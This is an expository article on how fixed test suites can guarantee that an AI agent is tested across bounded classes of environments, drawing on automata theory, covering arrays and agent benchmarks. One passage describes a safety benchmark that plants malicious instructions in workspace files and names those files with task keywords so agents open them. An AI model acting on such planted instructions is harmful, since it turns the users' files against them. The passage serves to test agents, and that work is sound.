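# Fixed test suites that guarantee coverage of an AI agent in every environment of a bounded class

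## What a fixed test suite is and what it can be asked to guarantee

A fixed test suite is a set of tests chosen before any of them is run. The tester does not draw tests at random or change later tests based on earlier results. Most benchmarks for AI agents, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare systems, have this form. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that works through many steps, such as opening a file, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

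Nobody can run an agent in every environment it might meet in use. A narrower goal is to define a bounded class of environments, such as all those with at most n states, and prove that a fixed suite misses none of them. Theorems of this kind are old. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, trace the testing of finite-state machines to a 1956 paper by Edward Moore on "gedanken-experiments", thought experiments with sealed machines. Related results come from the study of mazes, networks and combinatorial designs. The usefulness of these theorems for an AI agent depends on what the suite covers, and people use "coverage" to mean several different things.

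### Agents, environments and states

An agent chooses an action, its environment returns an observation, and the agent chooses again. The environment's state between turns is everything about it that affects how it will respond from then on. The agent may see only part of this state. For example, a file in an unopened folder is part of a computer workspace's state even if the agent never learns that the file exists.

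The simplest exact model is the finite-state machine. It has finite sets of states, inputs and outputs, and two rules that give the next state and the output for each pair of state and input. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. It is either locked or unlocked, and a visitor can insert a coin or push the bar. Pushing the locked bar gives the output "locked". A coin gives no visible response but unlocks the bar, and a push then gives "free" and lets the visitor through (an ordinary turnstile then locks again). Someone who only pushes will never discover the unlocked state. The sequence push, coin, push visits both states.

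Real agents have far more states than this. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, treats the state space of a language-model agent as effectively infinite because the agent works in natural language. Any bound of n states is therefore an assumption made by the tester.

### Fixed, adaptive and random tests

In a fixed test, also called a preset test, the tester chooses the whole sequence of inputs in advance, whereas in an adaptive test each input may depend on the outputs so far. Yannakakis makes this distinction in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*.

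A three-state machine from Lee and Yannakakis illustrates the difference between fixed and adaptive tests. Input *a* leaves the state unchanged, and input *b* moves the machine from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. In state 1 the machine outputs 0 on *a* and 1 on *b*; in state 2 it outputs 1 on either; in state 3 it outputs 0 on either. Suppose a tester wants to find the unknown starting state. The fixed test sends *a* and then *b*, whatever the machine outputs. The outputs 01 mean that the machine started in state 1, 11 means state 2, and 00 means state 3. An adaptive tester also begins with *a*, but can stop if the output is 1, since only state 2 gives it. The adaptive test is at most one input shorter here, but on some larger machines the fixed test is exponentially longer than the adaptive one.

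A test suite is fixed once the tester stops choosing tests, however they were chosen. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for agents trained by trial, error and reward. Most test methods in that field tailor the suite to the one agent under test, so its value for other agents is unclear. Betten and colleagues instead ran a group of trained agents on candidate tests, kept a test only if at least one agent passed it, and preferred tests that many agents failed. This selection relied heavily on observed behaviour, but testers could use the finished suite unchanged on any further agent.

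A fixed test suite can still be random. A tester can draw a hundred tests at random, write them down and never change them in response to the agent's behavior, but their coverage is only probable. Majumdar and Niksic (2018), in *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?*, study faults that split a computer network into parts that cannot reach each other. With five servers, a tester might want every pair to be separated by a split in at least one test. A deterministic method is to number the servers in binary and make one split per digit, with the zeros on one side and the ones on the other. Five servers need three digits, and any two different numbers differ in at least one digit, so three splits are always enough. Majumdar and Niksic prove a bound for random splits, which implies that eleven are enough with a probability of at least 99 percent.

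None of this removes the randomness inside the agent. Betten and colleagues could remove it because they worked in simulators. Their test case consists of a starting state and a key that fixes every pseudo-random choice of the simulator, and they had each agent take its most likely action. Testers of commercial language models often lack that option. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) left the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, at the provider's default because it could not be set to zero. With such an agent, a fixed suite keeps what the tester presents the same, but two runs of the same test can still end differently.

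### One suite for the whole class

The guarantee turns on the order of two phrases, "for every environment" and "there is a suite". Imagine four sealed boxes, each with a left button, a right button and a lamp. The lamp comes on when two particular presses follow one another, and the four boxes have the four possible codes: LL, LR, RL and RR. For every box there is a script of two presses that lights its lamp. But no script of two presses lights all four lamps. A coverage guarantee is a claim of the harder kind, in which the tester commits to the suite before anyone reveals the box:

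there is a suite T such that, for every environment E in the class, some test in T covers E.

Now let the tester use scripts of three presses, and start each box afresh for each script. Four candidate tests do the following.

| Test | Box LL | Box LR | Box RL | Box RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L, R | lights | lights | – | – |
| L, R, L | – | lights | lights | – |
| R, R, L | – | – | lights | lights |
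| L, L, L | lights | – | – | – |

Only R, R, L lights box RR, so the suite must include it, and it also lights box RL. Adding L, L, R covers the other two boxes. Two tests are therefore enough, and one test cannot cover all four boxes because three presses contain only two consecutive pairs. This is a hitting-set problem, in which each environment has a set of tests that cover it and the goal is to find a small suite containing at least one test from each set. Majumdar and Niksic call such a suite a covering family. Choosing the tests before knowing which box is on the table means that at least one of the two is wasted, because it does not light that box.

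The same wording works for harder classes. Test theorists call the class a fault domain when its members are the possible faulty systems, and recent theory such as *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) still defines completeness relative to a fault domain. Without a limit like this, the guarantee fails. Vaandrager and Melse point out that if the longest test has N inputs, a machine can behave perfectly for N inputs and go wrong on the next.

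### Three meanings of coverage

Software engineers have used "coverage" for decades to mean the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Bhardwaj offers five more measures for agents: coverage of the tools they use, the decision paths they follow, the states they visit, the boundary cases they face and the models they run on. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough. For guarantees over a bounded class, the most damaging mistake is to confuse three set-ups that differ in who chooses the actions and in what is unknown.

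A fixed test suite can be a list of environments. The tester sets each environment to an initial state and lets the agent interact with it, which is how *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) defines a test case. Coverage here means that the list includes every environment, or every combination of settings, that the tester meant to include. Covering arrays achieve the latter with surprisingly short lists. This coverage does not guarantee that the agent reaches every state within an environment. For example, an agent that never inserts a coin never encounters an unlocked turnstile, however many locked turnstiles are on the list.

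This is a practical problem for safety tests. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) has 180 test instances built from 15 tasks in banking, law and consulting, with workspaces of 115 to 328 files. Many of the instances contain a malicious instruction planted where the agent might read it. The agent is less likely to open the planted file when there are more files, so Yang and colleagues named some planted files with keywords from the task to make them more likely to be opened. For attacks that depend on the agent finding the planted text, they report both how often the agent read it and how often the attack succeeded. A low success rate alone could mean that the agent resisted the instruction or that it never saw it, and only resistance is evidence about its judgement.

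With an **action script**, the tester chooses the actions and the environment is unknown. *Universal Plans* (Timperi, LaValle and LaValle, 2024) examines whether a single sequence of moves, carried out blindly, can bring a robot to its goal in every maze of a given kind, whatever the walls, start and goal. It shows that this is possible on grids where a move into a wall leaves the robot in place, because an infinite sequence containing every finite string of moves visits every cell of every finite connected grid. For graphs of bounded size, there are also finite scripts, called universal traversal sequences.

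But the script would visit the same cells whatever carried it out, so running it doesn't test the agent. To learn something about the agent, the tester has to stop the script at a state of interest and let the agent take over. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents trained to play Super Mario Bros. A search program found a sequence of moves that completes the level and recorded the points from which a wrong move leads to certain death. Each test replays the moves up to one of these points and then lets the agent play the next 40 steps. In the simplest of their suites, the agent with the largest set of moves lost a life in about 38 percent of runs, compared with about 10 percent for the agent with the smallest set.

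Those scripts came from a search of one known game level, so they carry no guarantee for other levels. The handover would also work with a universal script, but a language-model agent adds a difficulty because its next action depends on the record of its earlier steps. After a handover, that record either includes actions the agent did not choose or omits them, so the agent may behave differently than if it had got there by itself.

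**An input sequence for the agent.** The tester treats the agent as a black box and plays the role of its environment, sending observations and recording the agent's actions. Lee and Yannakakis assume that the tester also has a specification machine, which describes how the system should behave, and wants to know whether the system matches it. Yannakakis presents the problem as a game in which the opponent picks any machine from an agreed set and the tester must reach the right verdict. A test suite is called m-complete if it detects every faulty machine with at most m states.

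An m-complete test suite relies on a limit to the agent's complexity, whereas an action script relies on a limit to the environment's. Proving that a script reaches every state of every 20-state environment therefore doesn't show that an agent with 20 internal states would respond correctly throughout, nor does proving that a suite is m-complete identify the states of a given environment.

### Reaching a situation and judging what the agent does there

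Testers decide whether a run passes or fails using an oracle, a function that takes the record of the run and returns a verdict. For example, an oracle might return "fail" if the agent loses a life within 40 steps. Majumdar and Niksic state that their theorems guarantee only that the tests meet every coverage goal, and they leave writing oracles to the programmer.

Specification machines make this easy, since any output that departs from the specification is a failure. In *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021), a suite is sound if every conforming system in the class passes all the tests, exhaustive if every nonconforming system in the class fails at least one, and complete if it is both. A complete suite therefore both covers and judges. AI agents rarely come with a specification of that precision. Huo and colleagues observe that the same request can have many acceptable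 answers, and that acceptability may depend on the wording and on who is asking. Testers also apply different rules. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), two benchmarks for the same risk can disagree because one tests for a single forbidden action and the other for a pattern across many scenarios.

In ordinary program code, tests can run many lines without detecting faults in them. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten open-source agent systems, looking at the code that processes the language model's output. On average, the tests ran 44 percent of that code's lines and detected 34 percent of the small faults that the researchers planted in it. For the best-tested system, Kimi Code, the figures were 93 and 71 percent.

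Whole agents show the same gap. Yadav planted defects in customer-service agents and ran fixed suites before and after. When he removed a tool from the retail agent, the six hand-written tasks that needed the tool and had passed before all failed. The number of passes still rose, from 20 to 21 out of 48, because each task ran only once and chance changes on other tasks outweighed these failures. The suite fully covered the defect, but the defect did not show in its average score. Another defect made the agent pass every customer on to a human. On 50 generated retail scenarios, automatic checks of the final records showed no drop in the pass rate, while a language model that read the conversations recorded a drop of 20 percentage points. In some of those scenarios the correct outcome was to leave the records unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could pass the automatic checks.

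## Setting the bound on the class of environments

Any proof of coverage needs a limit on the class of environments, and that limit largely determines how much testing the suite requires. The combination lock, which Moore introduced in his 1956 paper, illustrates both points. It is an environment with n states in a row. In every state but the last, one action leads to the next state and all others lead back to the start. The n − 1 correct actions, in order, are the lock's code.

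### Why no finite suite works without a bound

No finite test suite can reach every state of every finite environment. If the longest test in a suite has L actions, a lock with L + 2 states has a code of L + 1 actions, so no test in the suite reaches its last state. Vaandrager and Melse make a similar point about machines that go wrong just after the longest test.

*MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks on Apple's macOS, ends a run when the agent reaches a maximum number of steps, as most agent benchmarks do. Even the most capable agent cannot reach anything that takes more steps than this maximum, and neither could a script with the same limit.

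A tester cannot find the bound by watching the environment. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that any finite record of a machine's behaviour also fits larger machines. Observation can therefore show that an environment has at least 50 states, but never that it has at most 50. The tester has to derive the upper bound from knowledge of how the environment works inside, or assume it.

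### What a bound on states costs

A lock with n states and d actions has d^(n−1) possible codes. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, use this to prove a lower bound on testing. If a string of n − 1 actions appears nowhere in the tests, the lock with that code gives the same responses as an environment without the last state. A suite that covers all the locks must therefore contain all d^(n−1) strings. With four actions, that is 262,144 strings for ten states and about 2.7 × 10^11 for twenty. At one string per second, the first suite takes three days and the second about 8,700 years.

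The bound holds for adaptive testers too, because this lock gives the same response to every action until it opens. Someone who already knows the code needs only n − 1 actions.

A script can contain every string and still miss a state. Suppose a lock has the code ABCD and the script is ABABCD. The first two actions are correct, but the second A is wrong and only returns the lock to its start. The next action, B, is then wrong too, and the lock stays shut although the script contains its code. Resetting the environment before each string fixes this. All d^(n−1) strings, each run from a fresh start, reach every reachable state of every deterministic environment with at most n states, because the shortest route to a state never visits a state twice and so has at most n − 1 actions.

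### Counting the environments in a class

A suite of scripts can be far smaller than the class it covers. In a deterministic environment with n states and d actions, each of the dn pairs of state and action leads to one of n states, and each state shows one of o observations. There are therefore n^(dn) × o^n such environments, or about 9.8 × 10^11 for five states, three actions and two observations. Some of these differ only in the names of their states, but counting those as one would reduce the total by a factor of at most 24. A tester who wanted to run an agent in each environment would need a list of them all, but 81 scripts of four actions each are enough to reach every reachable state in every one.

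Testers can limit a class in other ways, with very different counts.

| What the tester limits | Environments in the class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states, n | n^(dn) × o^n | 5 states, 3 actions, 2 observations: 9.8 × 10^11 |
| k settings with v values each | v^k | 10 settings with 3 values: 59,049 |
| Program length, up to L bits | about 2^(L+1) | 20 bits: about 2.1 million |
| Range of a continuous parameter | infinitely many | floor friction between 0 and 1 |

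**Settings.** Limiting the settings is the most natural way to bound the class for a tool-using agent, because the tester usually controls the operating system, language, permissions and other settings. The number of combinations of settings equals the number of environments only if each combination determines everything else about the environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) classifies environments by eight attributes with two values each, such as deterministic or not, fully or partly observable, and discrete or continuous in their actions. That makes at most 256 combinations, but each is a type with no limit on its members, so a suite with one environment of every type would cover very few of the possible environments. Even when the settings determine the environment, they don't limit the number of states it can have.

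A limit on program length restricts how irregular an environment can be. The environment can still have an enormous number of states, since a short program can describe, for example, a counter that runs to a billion. But an arbitrary code of 19 actions, with four to choose from at each step, takes 38 bits to write down. Programs of up to 20 bits can therefore produce only a tiny share of the 2.7 × 10^11 possible codes, mostly ones that follow a simple rule, such as repeating the same action 19 times.

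Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, describe a measure with no length limit at all. Their universal intelligence measure takes in every environment that a program can compute, provided the rewards are bounded. It is impossible to weight infinitely many environments equally, so they give each environment μ a weight that depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The score of an agent π is

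Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ and the sum runs over all the environments. Each extra bit halves the weight. No program can compute K for every environment, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, call the proposal a measure and not a test, because the score would take infinite time in each of infinitely many environments. They also argue that a test for any subject whatever has to adapt its speed and format to that subject. This second objection matters less to a tester who already knows the agent's interface.

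Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the idea into a usable test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). It samples programs instead of listing them, drawing random bits until they form a complete program. A program of ℓ bits therefore has probability 2^(−ℓ), and the agent's score is its average reward over the sample. Some programs never halt, and no procedure can identify all of them, so Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps per interaction cycle. About 90 percent stayed within that limit. The step limit is a second bound on the class that a computer can check.

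In AIQ, as in any class of programs, several programs can define the same environment, so 2^(L+1) overstates the number of distinct environments. Program length also depends on the programming language. In a language built around lists, environments that use lists have shorter programs and get more weight. "All environments of up to 20 bits" therefore doesn't define a specific class until the tester names the language.

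Sampling also loses the guarantee of coverage. Ten thousand draws have about a 99 percent chance of missing any particular 20-bit program. When Legg and Veness compared two agents, they ran both on the same sample to reduce noise. Such a sample is a fixed suite, but it isn't guaranteed to cover the class.

When a parameter such as friction is continuous, testing a finite list of values requires an extra assumption about how much can change between neighbouring values. Continuous actions are harder because d, the number of actions, becomes infinite. RoboFactory, a robot simulator in the survey by Li and colleagues, takes control signals in eight dimensions. Allowing only ten levels per dimension gives 10^8 actions, so a lock with three states has 10^16 codes. Language-model agents have much the same problem because their actions are mainly text. For example, each search phrase is a separate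 action for an agent with a search tool.

**Distance from known states.** Vaandrager and Melse think a small bound on the number of states is unrealistic for the machines they test, because each extra yes-or-no variable can double that number. They instead assume that every state lies within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. The same assumption works for environments. With 100 known states, four actions and k = 3, the tester follows each known route and then tries all 64 strings of three actions, which makes 6,400 scripts. Under this assumption, the environment may have up to 8,500 states. If the tester assumed only that there were at most 8,500 states, the test would need 4^8499 strings. The reduction depends entirely on the distance assumption, which fails if a lock needs a four-action code entered from a known state, because the unlocked state can then be more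 than three actions from any known state.

### Promises about structure that make a class cheap

The lock combines several unpleasant features, and a tester who can rule some of them out may pay much less.

Requiring that every move can be reversed by a single action shortens the scripts most. A ten-state lock with four actions cannot meet this condition, because wrong actions lead to the start from eight other states, and the start's four actions can lead back to at most four of them. If every move in the class can be reversed this way, there are scripts that visit all n states, with a length that grows only as a fixed power of n.

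In a simulator, the tester can check whether each action can be undone by one further action. At each state, the tester saves a copy, takes an action, then tries every action from the resulting state and compares each outcome with the saved copy. With four actions, that is at most 16 pairs of actions per state. Tool-using environments usually fail this check because an agent can undo renaming a file but not sending an email. The tester could remove the irreversible tools, but then the guarantee would leave out the actions that do the most damage.

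Hierons, in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing*, defines a **reliable reset** as one that takes the environment from any state back to its initial state. *ReversedQ* (2026) runs learning experiments on a lock in which any wrong action leads to a state with no way out. Without a reset, no script can cover two such locks whose correct first actions differ, because the script's first action is wrong in at least one of them. A reset makes coverage possible by letting the tester try again, but the tester still needs d^(n−1) strings.

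Resets also take time. In *MacAgentBench*, a fresh virtual machine is ready within 30 seconds. At 30 seconds each, 262,144 resets would take 91 days on one machine.

A tester can check a reset by comparing the disk afterwards with the original image, or by running the same tests in two different orders. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, warns that without an explicit reset, later tasks can inherit hidden state from earlier ones, which makes results depend on the order. If the two orders give different results in a deterministic environment, the reset is faulty. If the results match, the reset may still have a fault that these tests did not reveal.

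Visible state greatly helps an adaptive tester. If each state of the lock has its own label, the tester can find the code one action at a time. With ten states and four actions, this takes at most 144 actions, with up to 135 in failed attempts and nine in the final run. A fixed script can't react to the labels, so they don't help it find the code any faster. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes the same point about learning, that an algorithm that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess every correct action of a lock at once. For a fixed suite, labels are mainly useful afterwards, for confirming which states a run reached.

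Visibility fails if two saved states look the same but respond differently to some action. It fails in WebArena, a set of working websites for testing agents, because the agent sees only the active tab or part of a page.

Hidden state can make learning hard even when the learner can reset to later states. In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, Gene Li (2026) considers a learner that can also start from a random mix of later states. In one construction, there are four hidden states at every step and almost every observation is new, so the learner can't tell which of the four it is in. Li proves that any deterministic learning algorithm of a certain kind then needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This theorem is about learning to act well. A tester who only wants to reach the later states has an easier task, because starting there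 is enough.

All the counts so far depend on **determinism**. If the same action in the same state can have different results, a script reaches its target only with some probability. A tester can check this by replaying a script several times from the same start. Live websites tend to fail the check because their content and pop-ups keep changing, but a simulator may pass once the tester fixes its random seed.

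How far these checks can go depends on what runs the environment. Li and colleagues distinguish environments that run on written code from those in which a neural network predicts the next state. With code, the tester can read the rule for each move and sometimes prove that a promise holds everywhere. In WebDreamer, a language model predicts how a web page will respond to an action, so the tester can look for violations but has no rules to read.

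### How a bound goes wrong

The most common error is to count too little as state. A tester might count an application's screens and set n = 12, leaving out files, accounts, settings and application caches. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on five operating systems, notes that agents routinely change all of these. Twenty files that may each be present or absent already make over a million states, even ignoring their contents.

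Some of the state isn't on the machine. *OS-Omni* resets each system differently, for example by restoring a snapshot on Linux and by cloning a simulator for iOS. None of these operations can recall a message that has reached an outside server. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents with memory, keeps its hidden answers out of the agent's file system but leaves the network connected, because the agent needs it to call its language model. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed the documentation of resets in agent benchmarks. In one case, the sources described a reset of the container, the sealed workspace in which the agent runs, but didn't give the same evidence for state outside it. In another, they reported no check that all the relevant state had returned to its original value.

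The starting state is also easy to overlook. If a suite covers every combination of settings but always begins with a clean workspace, its class has only one starting state per combination. Agents in use often take over work that another agent left half done. *SWE-Residual* (2026) built tests from such leftovers. It let earlier agents work on coding tasks for up to eight hours and kept suitable final states, 165 from one benchmark and 33 from another. The states from the second benchmark included running programs, which a copy of the files alone would have missed. A class that allows only clean starts excludes all 198 states.

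Another mistake is to bound a model of the environment and assume that the bound holds for the environment itself. The lock in *ReversedQ* has four named states: a start, a dead end and two locks. But the correct action changes from step to step, so the step number is also part of the state because it affects what happens next. A task of H steps therefore has about 2H states, and a suite built for n = 4 would be far too small. Simulated websites raise the same problem on a larger scale. A proof that a suite visits every state of a simulated shop applies to the simulation, and its value for the real shop depends on how similar the two are. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less on checking how closely it matches the real one.

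Testers may also choose the bound to fit their test budget. With four actions and a budget of a million strings, the largest possible bound is n = 10. A budget a thousand times larger raises it only to 15. This calculation uses no information about the environment, so a suite may be complete for all environments with up to ten states and still guarantee nothing about an office workspace.

A better reason for a small n is that large parts of a system may not affect the property under test. Peled and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the system's complexity with respect to that property. For example, whether an agent can delete a protected file might depend on a few permissions and not on the text of every document. The tester then has to show that the omitted parts don't matter, for instance by varying them and checking whether the result changes.

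When no value of n can be justified, Peled and colleagues would run the same methods for as long as time and memory allow, with a guarantee that depends on the time spent. For a suite of scripts, that guarantee is naturally stated as a depth, the number of actions from the start. For example, with four actions there are 262,144 strings of nine actions. Running all of them, each from a reliable reset, reaches every state within nine actions of the start in any deterministic environment with those four actions, however many states it has.

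## Listing the environments to run

Settings that bound a class also give the tester a list of environments to run, one for each combination of values. A shop testing a customer-service agent might vary whether the network fails, whether the customer is a guest and whether the agent has read-only access to orders. Ten such yes/no settings give 2^10 = 1,024 environments, and each additional one doubles the number. Combinatorial testing uses a shorter list that still guarantees that every combination of values for any few settings appears in at least one test.

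### Covering arrays

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines a covering array of strength t as a table with a column for each setting and a row for each test, in which any t columns contain every combination of their values at least once. Testers call strength 2 "pairwise". For three yes/no settings, four tests are enough for strength 2.

| Test | Network fails | Guest customer | Read-only access |
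|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From top to bottom, the rows of the table have 00, 01, 10 and 11 in the first two columns, 00, 01, 11 and 10 in the first and third, and 00, 11, 01 and 10 in the last two. Every pair of settings therefore takes all four combinations of values. Three tests would be too few, because each test covers only one of the four combinations for a given pair.

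The table leaves out four of the eight environments, including 111. Suppose the agent promises a refund it cannot make, but only when the network fails, the customer is a guest and access is read-only. All four tests pass despite this fault.

Every row of this table has an even number of 1s. The same rule works for any number of settings, k. The first k − 1 values can be anything, and the last value makes the number of 1s even, so the array has strength k − 1 and contains half of all the environments. For ten settings, that is still 512 tests. Lower strengths allow much shorter lists.

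### How the list grows

Lawrence and colleagues give the following sizes for ten yes/no settings.

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 6 |
| 3 | 960 | 12 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 24 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 48 to 56 |
| 6 | 13,440 | 96 to 116 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The sizes for strengths 2 to 4 are proven minimums. For strengths 5 and 6, the minimum was known only to lie in the range given when the survey appeared.

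The six-test array has a simple construction. The tester starts with a row of ten 0s and adds five more rows. In these five rows, each column gets three 1s and two 0s, in a different arrangement for each column. There are exactly ten ways to choose three rows out of five, one for each setting:

```
0000000000
1111110000
1110001110
1001101101
0101011011
0010110111
```

Any two columns contain 00 in the first row. They have six 1s between them in the other five rows, so they both have a 1 in some row, which gives 11. Because their 1s are not all in the same rows, each column also has a 1 where the other has a 0, which gives 10 and 01. The same method covers every pair among 100 settings with 10 tests and every pair among 1,000 settings with 14.

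Settings with more values require more tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put the number of tests roughly in proportion to v^t × log k, for k settings with v values each and a strength of t. Adding settings therefore adds few tests, whereas raising the strength by one multiplies the number of tests by about v. Twenty settings with ten values each give 10^20 environments. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, one tool covers all pairs of values in 180 tests, but covering all combinations of four values may take about 20,000.

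Most cases have no neat construction, so many programs build the array greedily. The program lists all the combinations to cover, picks the row that contains the most of them, crosses those off and repeats until none are left. With three yes/no settings there are 12 pairs, and each row contains three. If the program starts with 000, it can then pick 011, 101 and 110, which each add three new pairs and complete the four-test array above. But 111 also adds three new pairs after 000. If the program picks 111, no remaining row adds more than two, and it ends up with five or six tests, depending on its later choices.

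For ten yes/no settings at strength 3, the greedy method needs at most 52 rows. A random row contains any given combination with probability 1/8, so some row must contain at least an eighth of the combinations still on the list. At most 960 × (7/8)^n combinations therefore remain after n rows, and this falls below one at n = 52. In practice, greedy programs do much better, although they usually choose a good next row rather than the best one, which is hard to compute. The NIST guide prints a strength-3 array for ten settings with 13 rows, one more than the minimum.

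### Settings that exclude one another

Some combinations cannot occur; for example, a refund tool can't time out if the agent has no refund tool. Deleting the impossible rows from a finished array is a mistake, because each row also contains possible combinations.

Suppose the three settings are whether the refund tool is present, whether it times out and whether the customer is a guest. The second row of the four-test array, 011, is now impossible. Without it, no test combines a guest customer with a missing tool or with a timeout. The tester has to build a new array that covers every possible pair using only possible rows. The smallest one is 000, 001, 110, 111 and either 100 or 101. The constraint reduces the class from eight environments to six but increases the number of tests from four to five.

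Constraints often remove few environments. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 34 of 36 combinations are valid. NIST's free tool, ACTS, accepts constraints and builds an array that satisfies them. The guarantee then depends on the constraints being correct. If a tester rules out "administrator with read-only access" because the shop's policy forbids it, the suite will never include an account misconfigured that way.

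### How many settings interact in real failures

A pairwise array is certain to include the conditions for a fault only if two values are enough to trigger it. NIST therefore studied how many values real failures had required. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared the results with those of earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 guide added network security software and TCAS, a program that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of values.

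| System | 1 value | 2 values | 3 values | 4 values | 5 values | 6 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Pairwise tests would have created the conditions for 53 to 97 percent of these failures, and no failure needed more than six values. The guide also reports on 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. Of these, 93 percent needed only one value to trigger them, and none needed more than three.

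These records are incomplete, since only 109 of 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions. Researchers planted the TCAS faults themselves. All the figures come from failures that somebody noticed and managed to explain, so they probably over-represent simple failures. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found that hard-to-reproduce bugs tend to involve more interacting factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six values, but says that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

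None of these systems resembles a present-day AI agent. The closest case in the 2004 paper is Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Pairwise tests detected over 80 percent of the bugs that affected whether its planner found a plan and whether the plan was correct, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

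There seems to be no comparable count for agents that use language models, and results from a related kind of system give some reason for doubt. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four small models 1,500 questions about pictures and damaged the picture, the wording of the question or both. There were five types of damage to each, at four levels of strength. The type and strength of damage to the picture and to the wording make four settings with 400 combinations, and the study ran all of them. It then took the questions that a model answered correctly without damage and with every type of damage to the picture or the wording alone. For the two Qwen models, 26 to 29 percent of these questions failed under at least one combination.

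Wan and Wang could therefore check what share of the affected questions a shorter list would have found. Pairwise arrays of 25 tests found an average of 51 to 57 percent, depending on the model. If two of the four values had been enough to cause each failure, every pairwise array would have found all the affected questions. Running 25 tests in order of damage, strongest first, found 61 to 68 percent, and running 25 in an order learned from other models' failures found 66 to 80 percent.

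Unlike in NIST's studies, each level of damage in the experiment was a separate random edit, so a failure might depend on which letter of a question changed rather than how many. A customer-service agent may also react to details of wording that no named setting describes. The interaction figures for ordinary software are therefore a weak basis for choosing t for an agent. If the class is small enough, a tester can run every combination on one version of the agent and see which value of t would have found the failures.

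### The order of events

A covering array fixes the settings for a whole run, but some faults depend on the order of events. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, failure reports involving several events usually mention that one event came before another, though not necessarily directly. A sequence covering array of strength t is a list of event orderings that together include every possible order of any t events, possibly with other events in between.

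For strength 2, two tests are always enough, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed. For strength 3, an example is a customer-service task with four events: the network fails (A), the customer changes the address (B), a manager withdraws a permission (C) and another agent edits the order (D). NIST's array has six tests: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. Each test contains four ordered triples. The first, for example, contains ADB, ADC, ABC and DBC. Together the six tests contain each of the 24 possible triples exactly once, so no shorter list would work.

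Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders. NIST's library covers every order of any three of them with 14 tests, and every order of any four with 72. For 100 events, 44 tests cover every order of any three.

With an agent, the tester must trigger each event while the agent is still working. If the agent finishes the task after the second event in ADBC, the run covers only A before D. Each event also occurs just once per test, so these arrays don't cover a network that fails twice.

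In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the six-test array to a language model, though not to an agent. They reordered the four options in multiple-choice questions and checked whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, changed its answer. On four subjects they also ran all 23 alternative orders. The six orders found 78 to 100 percent of the unstable questions that all 23 found. They knew of only two earlier uses of combinatorial testing on language models, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that varied medical prompts.

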